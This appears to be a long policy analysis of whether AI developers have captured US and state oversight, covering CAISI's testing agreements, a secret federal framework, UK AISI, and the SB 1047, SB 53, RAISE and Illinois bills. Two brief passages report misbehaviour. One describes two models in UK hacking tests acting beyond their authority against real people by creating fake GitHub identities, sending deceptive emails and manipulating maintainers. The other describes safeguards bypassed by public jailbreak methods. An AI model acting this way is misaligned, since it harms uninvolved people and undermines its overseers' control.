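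Testers also need facts that only the developer has, such as which tools the model normally works with and whether the test questions appeared in its training data. Without these facts, they will overrate a model that has already seen the questions and underrate one tested without its usual tools. They need enough time, too. If a full set of tests takes 20 working days and the developer allows five, the team has to rush the tests or drop most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a review before release may be too short to identify the risks.

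A developer can punish a testing body without cancelling their agreement. It can send the next model a week later, leave the safeguards on, or answer the testers' questions slowly, and blame a busy launch for all of it. Testers who expect this may soften a report without being asked. But developers also depend on government testers, who may know things about weapons and hacking that companies don't, and a company that shut them out would find it harder to present itself as careful. The testers still depend on the developer more, because it can release a model without the test.

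### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

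The two institutes still published some results. In November 2024 they reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American testers wrote that publicly known methods had got past its safeguards in most cases. Anthropic stayed in the partnership. In May 2026 a government spokesperson described the partnerships with both companies as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That a testing body could publish an unwelcome finding and keep its access is some evidence of expertise-sharing. The evidence would be stronger if the finding had been more embarrassing for Anthropic, but other companies' safeguards were failing in much the same way.

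On 5 May 2026 the unit, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST said the unit had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say what had changed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic got easier terms.

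A testing body with five agreements should depend less on any one developer than a body with two. If one developer withdrew, the unit could still test the other four, and the withdrawal would be noticeable, but only if the public knew who took part. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Visitors found an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's own site. The department gave no explanation. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, and it hid little because news organisations had already covered them, but it was unusual because governments don't often remove good news about themselves.

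### The June order and the halt on publication

President Trump signed his executive order on model testing four weeks after that announcement. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed the government 90 days with a model, but the final text allows up to 30. The order requires officials to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and officials may help developers choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The order does not mention CAISI, which had already been testing models for such dangers.

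A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, identifies the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some people in the administration thought the order had given CAISI's job to a new group.

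The evidence that developers wanted the halt is weak. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The halt also stopped public reports of a kind that American developers had good reason to like, on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised these reports in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI can test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them, so it does not risk losing access by criticising them.

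CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the June export controls, which led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). But CAISI's results had little influence on the administration's decision, according to Transformer. Officials then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

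### A framework that only participants can read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for these reviews. In July Cairncross's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to 杨's *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. An official later said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* names only those three as having commented on the draft before the deadline.

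On 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House planned to show it to nobody else, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

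Some of the rulebook's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Developers are to submit models as close to launch as possible, which makes the test more realistic, but a serious fault is expensive to fix at that stage. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment and the company's employees have limited access to it. Few developers would have asked for that limit, so the three companies probably did not get everything they wanted.

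Open models appear to be outside the framework. Some observers think this helps companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will instead prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. If banks, hospitals and federal agencies start to insist on a reviewed model, an open developer that can't get a review will lose sales however good its model is. If they don't, the open developer benefits by avoiding a delay of up to 30 days. Researchers can investigate this without seeing the framework, because many public bodies publish their purchasing rules.

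### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this private. Criminals can use a report that lists the attacks a model can carry out to choose which model to try. Developers can train a model on published test questions, which makes a high score mean little. A hacking test may also expose unfixed flaws in real software. Even Budd, who wanted the reports back, accepted that foreign adversaries might steal American technology or interfere with it.

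These reasons apply much better to the tests than to the framework. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official who defended keeping the framework private did not claim it was classified, telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Publishing a definition of "state of the art" would not help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is a particular problem when rules are voluntary, because compliance depends on public pressure and people can't object to a developer breaking a promise they have never read.

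A lawsuit has not made the framework public either. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Industry capture or White House control

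White House control explains most of these events even without industry influence. White House officials halted the reports and gave other agencies the lead on testing. The administration also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and delayed one of OpenAI's. Both companies were frustrated by reviews they considered inconsistent, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Companies that had captured their overseer would presumably have received better treatment.

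The unit's position weakened further in the autumn. CAISSI, as it was now called, had lost two directors within months and had no permanent one. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the story, which ABC News published in November, feared the office might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit prominence and money. The Commerce Department had meanwhile removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). That story was about a different part of the department, but CAISSI's scientists may have lost a protection too.

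Capture is still possible under White House control, and may be easier. A developer that wanted to suppress a finding would once have had to win over scientists at NIST, their director and perhaps the commerce secretary. If results go to a political office first, one sympathetic official may be enough, and there may be no public draft to compare with the final version. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to distrust federal oversight of AI. Transformer reports that several business leaders were among those who fought over the ban on Anthropic's models. Anthropic got help from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed Commerce to work with it on reopening access. This kind of influence benefits whichever company has friends in the administration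 at the time, which is different from an industry steering its regulator over many decisions.

The joint edits are the best place to look for capture. It would be serious evidence if the draft had required developers to switch off their safeguards for the test, the three companies asked to make this optional, and the final version did so over the objections of government testers. If the edits mostly corrected technical mistakes or tightened the protection of trade secrets, they would look more like expertise-sharing. It is a pity that the companies commented together, because research on lobbying suggests that officials can learn from rivals' disagreements, and a joint text hides them. For now, the evidence for White House control is good, and capture through the framework is a reasonable suspicion that the administration could settle by releasing the draft and the edits.

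The administration's next step was closer to what critics of weak regulation fear. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls at the end of September. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check what they do. Still, Trump had opposed burdensome AI regulation for years, so the companies may not have needed to persuade him.

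### How Britain's institute compares

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent and also sits inside the executive, which makes it a useful comparison.

| | American unit | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million regularly; about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement |
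| Public findings | Halted in June 2026 | Still publishing in August 2026 |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Government department |

Transformer puts the funding ratio at almost six to one, instead of about eight to one, when it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

In the summer of 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests in July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, according to Nolan, and it has since begun building stricter network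 controls and live monitoring.

The episode shows that the institute had more access than an ordinary customer, who could not have switched those safeguards off. It also suggests that a testing body can depend on developers and still criticise them, since the institute could have blamed its own network settings and kept quiet. The harder test is whether the institute, having criticised two of its most important suppliers, will receive their next few models as early and with as few safeguards as before.

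British ministers could still stop publication, as the White House did. The institute's larger budget allows more independent work but doesn't protect it from such a decision. The difference in publishing therefore seems to come mainly from what each government has wanted so far.

### What businesses put in writing

Governments also learn from written comments on proposed rules. In November 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that businesses supply less evidence than most other groups in comments of the same length. Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

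In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a civil-society group about nine, and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of self-citations, only ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The conclusion is fair, but comparing comments at equal length removes much of the difference in volume, which was Wagner's original worry. If a company files 200 pages and a charity files five, the company may exhaust the agency's staff even though the charity cites more sources per page. Trade associations also complicate the result because they cited legal sources at more than three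 times the rate of individual businesses. Companies may be leaving the legal argument to groups that speak for them.

Counting citations also misses information that only a developer has. An engineer at OpenAI could describe an unpublished test result in one paragraph, with no citation. Officials might find that paragraph the most useful they received, but they would have no way to check the result.

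The study does not measure whether comments changed anything, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. Earlier research is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final American rules. Alexander Love, who studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

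Above all, the researchers had no data on phone calls, dinners or private meetings, and they acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Three developers privately edited the draft of the August framework, which had no public docket, so a study of public comments would find no industry influence on it.

### Access by law, independent money and a duty to publish

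A law could require developers to hand over their most capable models for testing before release. The European Commission can already demand access to models for evaluation. The Congressional Research Service presents compulsory testing as an option for Congress and cites a 2025 bill that would require it for certain systems. Developers might not strongly oppose the principle. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all support independent testing but disagree about Washington's role. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five large developers and describes them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules". To be effective, a law would have to specify the version of the model, the information that comes with it and a minimum number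 of days for testing. Otherwise, a developer could comply by providing a restricted model only a few days before launch.

Opponents think even the voluntary scheme goes too far. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". A duty to submit a model is not a licence, but a slow test can delay a release as effectively as a refusal, so the law would need a deadline after which the developer could release the model. Storing sensitive details about every leading model on government computers would also attract hackers. Testers could reduce that risk by working on the developer's own machines, but the developer could then watch what they did.

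A more troubling objection, given the events of 2026, is that compulsory access would give more power to an administration that had already punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models. A law meant to make testers less dependent on companies could give politicians more control over both. This is a good reason to give the testing body some independence before expanding its powers, perhaps with a director whom the president could remove only for misconduct.

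Lawmakers have also discussed moving the unit out of the Commerce Department, whose purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding faults in a profitable product. Some have suggested the departments of Energy, War or State. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus".

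Money raises a similar problem. One House bill would double the unit's regular funding to $20 million, and a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $100 million, but Congress could cut either sum the next year. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier. Anthropic could pay $100 million with about 0.15% of a year's revenue at its August 2026 pace. But companies that pay for a service expect it to be quick, as drug companies do, and may expect a say in it. Bessent helped to draft a plan for an industry-funded body, answerable to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which technology and finance companies would help to set safety standards. The plan would shift some of the testers' dependence from Congress to the companies. A levy fixed by law would avoid this if the companies paying it had no seats on the body. Critics could still object that voters would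 find it hard to correct a body with guaranteed funding if it did its job badly.

Requiring testing bodies to publish would cost the least. American road-safety officials already publish crash-test data. The law could require AI testers to publish a short entry on each test within, say, 90 days, giving the model, the dates, whether the safeguards were off, whether the testers found a serious problem and whether anyone outside the team had changed their report. The methods could stay secret, and members of Congress with security clearance could see a full version.

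Developers could respond by sharing less, so this duty would work best alongside compulsory access. Security officials would object that even a brief entry could point hackers towards a weakness. The testers could withhold such an entry until the developer had fixed the fault or a set deadline had passed. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a finding secret by leaving the fault in place.

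## Frontier-AI bills in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each considered bills on frontier models between 2024 and 2026. State legislators tried to require by law several things that federal testers can only request, such as outside checks on developers, and some also wanted to ban the release of dangerous models. Most of the strictest clauses were removed before the bills became law. Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so outsiders can often date a removal to within a few days, but it is much harder to find out who asked for it.

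All the versions in the table apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The figures come from the bill texts, except those for Governor Kathy Hochul's unpublished draft, which come from press reports.

| Version | Release ban | Outside audits | Maximum penalties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | 72 hours | Developers of models costing over $100 million in computing |
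| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Yes | Yearly | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | 72 hours | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models |
| RAISE Act, 3 June 2025 | Yes | Yearly | $10 million, then $30 million | 72 hours | Same |
| RAISE Act, passed 12 June 2025 | Yes | None | $10 million, then $30 million | 72 hours | Same |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | No | None | $1 million per violation | 15 days | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
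| Hochul's draft, December 2025 | No | None | $1 million | 15 days | Same as SB 53 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | No | None | $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | No | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours | Same as SB 53 |

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes duties for developers and for the companies that rent them computing power, and a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to oversee them. Developers would have had to certify their compliance to the division under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking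 the rules even if no one had yet been hurt.

In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener in a public letter that it would support the bill if he changed it. The company got most of its main requests in the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Legislators limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They removed the Frontier Model Division and a section on uniform pricing for computing power.

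Anthropic lost on two points. Cloud companies would still have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The whistleblower protections still covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and applied even where the employer had broken no law.

Legislators made other changes in August that went beyond Anthropic's requests. They replaced the perjury clause with ordinary rules against false statements. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against them. Wiener defended reasonable care as a standard that courts had applied for centuries. People who modified someone else's model would count as developers only if they spent more than $10 million on the computing to do so.

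The bill was still by far the strictest of the four. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop any violation without waiting for harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing thresholds. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

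Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Its supporters included the advocacy groups that sponsored it, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, eight other California Democrats in Congress and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared it would harm open-source and academic research. Li was a respected independent voice, although Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

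Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

These criticisms are reasonable, but a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also ignores the setting in which people use them. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require, so the burden on developers probably mattered more to him than the veto message suggests. In September 2024, before the veto, he told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect, especially on open source. He may have reached this view on his own, or companies may have persuaded him.

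### SB 53 and the working group

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier models. Its final report, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. The group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, an incident-reporting system and more third-party risk assessment. It also considered company-level thresholds, such as headcount, generally unsuitable for AI because a small team can train a powerful model.

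Wiener then added transparency duties to SB 53, which had begun as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. The July version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The Assembly rewrote the bill again on 5 September, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that the late amendments cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed the audits. The signed law's whistleblower protections mostly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might get less protection.

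Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the rewrite. It had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. The timing suggests that the amendments made the endorsement easier, but Anthropic may not have requested all of them. It later supported compulsory audits in Illinois, which is weak evidence that it had not insisted on removing them from the California bill.

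OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a small part of this request by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but a voluntary agreement with a testing body does not replace the other duties.

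The Public Press asked Wiener for records of his contacts with industry during the rewrite. He didn't reply, and legislative officials refused to release the records, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence in California's open-records law.

### How New York lost its audits

Three versions of New York's RAISE Act from 2025 survive, which makes its history easier to follow. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Assembly member Alex Bores sent two drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and some replied in detail. Bores said that venture-capital groups in California declined to propose edits and later spent heavily to kill the bill.

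The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers. A first violation could cost a developer 5% of what it had spent on computing for its frontier models, and later violations 15%.

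By 3 June the sponsors had replaced these percentages from the March text with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same limits for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million, while for one that had spent $100 million it rose from $5 million to $10 million. The largest companies therefore gained, but there is no public explanation of who wanted the change. Fixed amounts are also easier for a court to apply because it doesn't have to calculate what the computing cost.

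The 3 June version of the New York bill still included the audits and whistleblower protections, but the next version, dated 9 June, did not. The 9 June State Senate text also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when someone else misused its model. A developer could now be held responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, according to Open States' timeline.

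Neither the New York bill that passed in June nor the law as amended in 2026 requires any audit. Legislators removed the audits before Hochul began negotiating. Two later accounts get this wrong. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, states that New York first passed an audit requirement and dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Springfield Business Journal reported that New York required a single audit.

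### Chapter amendments and Hochul's rewrite

In New York, months can pass between the legislature passing a bill and formally delivering it to the governor, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. During this time the governor can ask the sponsors for changes. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the sponsors promise to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, early in the next session. The public usually sees the new wording only after the signing. Sponsors have reason to agree because they want to avoid a veto, and the governor can influence the text without rejecting a popular bill.

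The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after it passed. Issie Lapowsky reported in Transformer, citing two people who had seen the draft, that Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's, almost word for word. The draft would remove the release ban, cut fines to $1 million, and use revenue instead of spending on computing to determine who had the main duties.

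According to Lapowsky's sources, these changes went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought. Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This suggests that the governor did not simply adopt the local lobby's requests. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that other companies wanted New York to follow California, so her draft may still have reflected national lobbying.

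Hochul received money from both sides. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in about $250,000 for her re-election. Ron Conway, an investor who backs the super PAC Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. One source told Lapowsky that Leading the Future, which had begun to attack Bores, had probably scared the governor. Hochul's spokeswoman said donations did not affect her decisions.

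The sponsors of New York's bill recovered some provisions in the final deal. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the deal restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which also applies when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" risks. New York also gained an oversight office that can write rules and is funded by fees from large developers.

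Hochul called the agreed changes "certain clarifications" in her signing memo of 19 December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The sponsors filed them on 8 January as a 455-line bill that repealed and replaced the original. The legislature passed the replacement before the original was due to take effect on 19 March.

### What the new wording changed

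The biggest loss in New York is probably early warning. Suppose a hacker steals a frontier model's weights and could use them to run the model without its safeguards. The June 2025 text would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft itself counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, when a report can do little to prevent the first deaths.

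The Public Press describes the new reporting duty as almost entirely retrospective, which is nearly right. But even if no one has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause covers only deception of the developer. Sending deceptive emails to strangers, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in British tests in 2026, would not by itself meet this definition. It might have under the June text, if the episode also demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

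There is a fair case for narrowing the old definition. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and AI agents now do so many small things unasked that a cautious developer might have filed many useless reports. But legislators could have fixed this clause without changing the one on stolen weights.

Part of the release ban survives, because large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and can be fined if they don't. A company that promises not to release a model that fails a certain test is therefore legally bound by that promise. But unlike the original ban, which developers could not change, the company can change its promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

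The fines are small beside the revenues of the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, which is $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in under half an hour. The original $30 million would have taken about four hours. A public finding that a company broke its own safety framework may worry it more than the fine.

Developers with less revenue still have to publish basic information about their frontier models and report critical incidents, but the clause on civil penalties for failing to do so names only large developers. A well-funded start-up that failed to report an incident would not face those penalties, even if its model was as capable as Anthropic's.

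### Illinois puts audits into law

Illinois adopted an independent audit requirement, which California and New York had given up on. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

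These audits test whether a company keeps its promises, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, although the auditor may recommend improvements to how it ensures compliance. The developer can also require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Even the state has a right only to a redacted copy of the report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report. Trade secrets are a good reason to redact what the public sees, but a weaker reason to withhold information from the official who has to enforce the law.

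Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the final bill, though they had backed opposing bills earlier that spring. OpenAI's was probably SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), though its synopsis doesn't name any backers. The bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety plan and a transparency report. Developers could have met those conditions by accepting EU safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had proposed to California.

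TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, argued that AI auditing did not yet have a trained profession or an agreed method, according to Tech Jack Solutions. These are real problems, but companies published accounts long before accountancy had settled standards, and a legal duty to hire auditors is one way to create the profession.

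Legislators changed the bill to meet some of these concerns. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI. Legislators also moved the date from 2027 to 2028. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The audit clause did not change between then and when the governor signed the bill.

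New York may follow. In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, introduced a bill to add yearly outside audits. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces his memo, in which he argues that the state has no way to verify that companies follow their plans. The bill would let regulators inspect the unredacted report and, from 2029, require companies to use state-accredited auditors.

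### Applying Carpenter's test

Under Carpenter's test, any of these changes counts as capture only if it shifted policy away from a benchmark for the public interest and deliberate industry action helped cause the shift. Possible benchmarks include the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the California working group's report and the views of independent experts. Each has flaws. Legislators who expect the governor to bargain may pass a stricter bill than they want. Newsom chose the working group's leaders, including an opponent of the bill he had just vetoed. Independent experts disagree with one another.

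Independent experts also sought some of the changes to these bills. Academic researchers wanted SB 1047 to protect people who modify open models, so the $10 million threshold was not simply a favour to companies. The working group recommended transparency and incident reporting, which supports SB 53's general approach but doesn't show that a release ban was a bad idea. In Illinois, the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, appears to have joined Anthropic in asking for clearer audit rules. If the industry helped write these changes, it probably improved the bills, and the changes look more like expertise-sharing than capture.

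Only the industry is known to have sought some of the changes. Anthropic publicly asked for SB 1047's civil penalties to apply only after harm or an imminent threat. This weakened the bill without removing its preventive force, because the attorney general could still have sought a court order earlier. Anthropic deliberately caused at least part of the change, but the change's effect on the public is debatable. A developer might take fewer precautions if it knew that early violations carried no civil penalty, or it might just spend less on lawyers.

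The case for capture is stronger for New York's lower fines, narrower incident reporting and lack of a release ban. These changes departed from the bill the legislature had passed and followed the California model, which companies wanted New York to adopt. Gounardes said the sponsors felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. In a poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, as did 73 of 79 letters to legislators. Few poll respondents would have known how the June text differed from Hochul's, so the poll is limited evidence of which version they preferred.

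It is much harder to show that lobbying caused Hochul's decision. She said she wanted a common standard for the leading technology states while Congress did nothing, a legitimate aim she could have held without any pressure. But that aim doesn't explain the weaker fines. The two states' rules already differed once she had accepted a different deadline and a new oversight office, and larger fines would not have made it harder for a company to follow both laws. The weaker fines are therefore better evidence of industry influence than the common safety framework is.

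The revenue threshold doesn't benefit the largest developers, which easily exceed it. Amodei has said that Anthropic proposed an early version of it to protect start-ups. The main beneficiaries are companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little, such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway's firm, SV Angel, both invested in it in 2024. These investments give two of the RAISE Act's opponents a possible motive for wanting the threshold, but don't prove that they asked for it. The working group's doubts about company-level thresholds suggest that it was a mistake regardless of who wanted it.

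Foreign developers may also benefit. The June text covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The sponsors had in mind the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. American developers had good reason to want a Chinese competitor covered, so the fact that DeepSeek avoided coverage is poor evidence that they controlled the draft.

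California and New York both removed audit requirements from their bills shortly before the final vote. Industry opposition is a plausible reason in both states, and the Public Press connects California's changes to complaints from technology lobbyists. But the public doesn't know who requested each deletion, or who requested the removal of New York's whistleblower protections. No one has explained why Hochul went further than Tech:NYC wanted, or why Illinois allowed developers to redact the state's copy of an audit. The extra year before Illinois's audits begin seems less suspicious, because auditors need time to train and the state agency needs time to prepare.

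### What drafts and meeting logs could settle

The three published RAISE texts from 2025 show that the audits were removed between 3 and 9 June, so Hochul's December negotiations could not have caused the change. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the dated versions of SB 1047, and Anthropic made its letter public, so anyone can compare its requests with what legislators did. Illinois published amendments to SB 315 in full before the vote. It also publishes witness slips, in which people and organisations register their position on a bill before a committee hearing.

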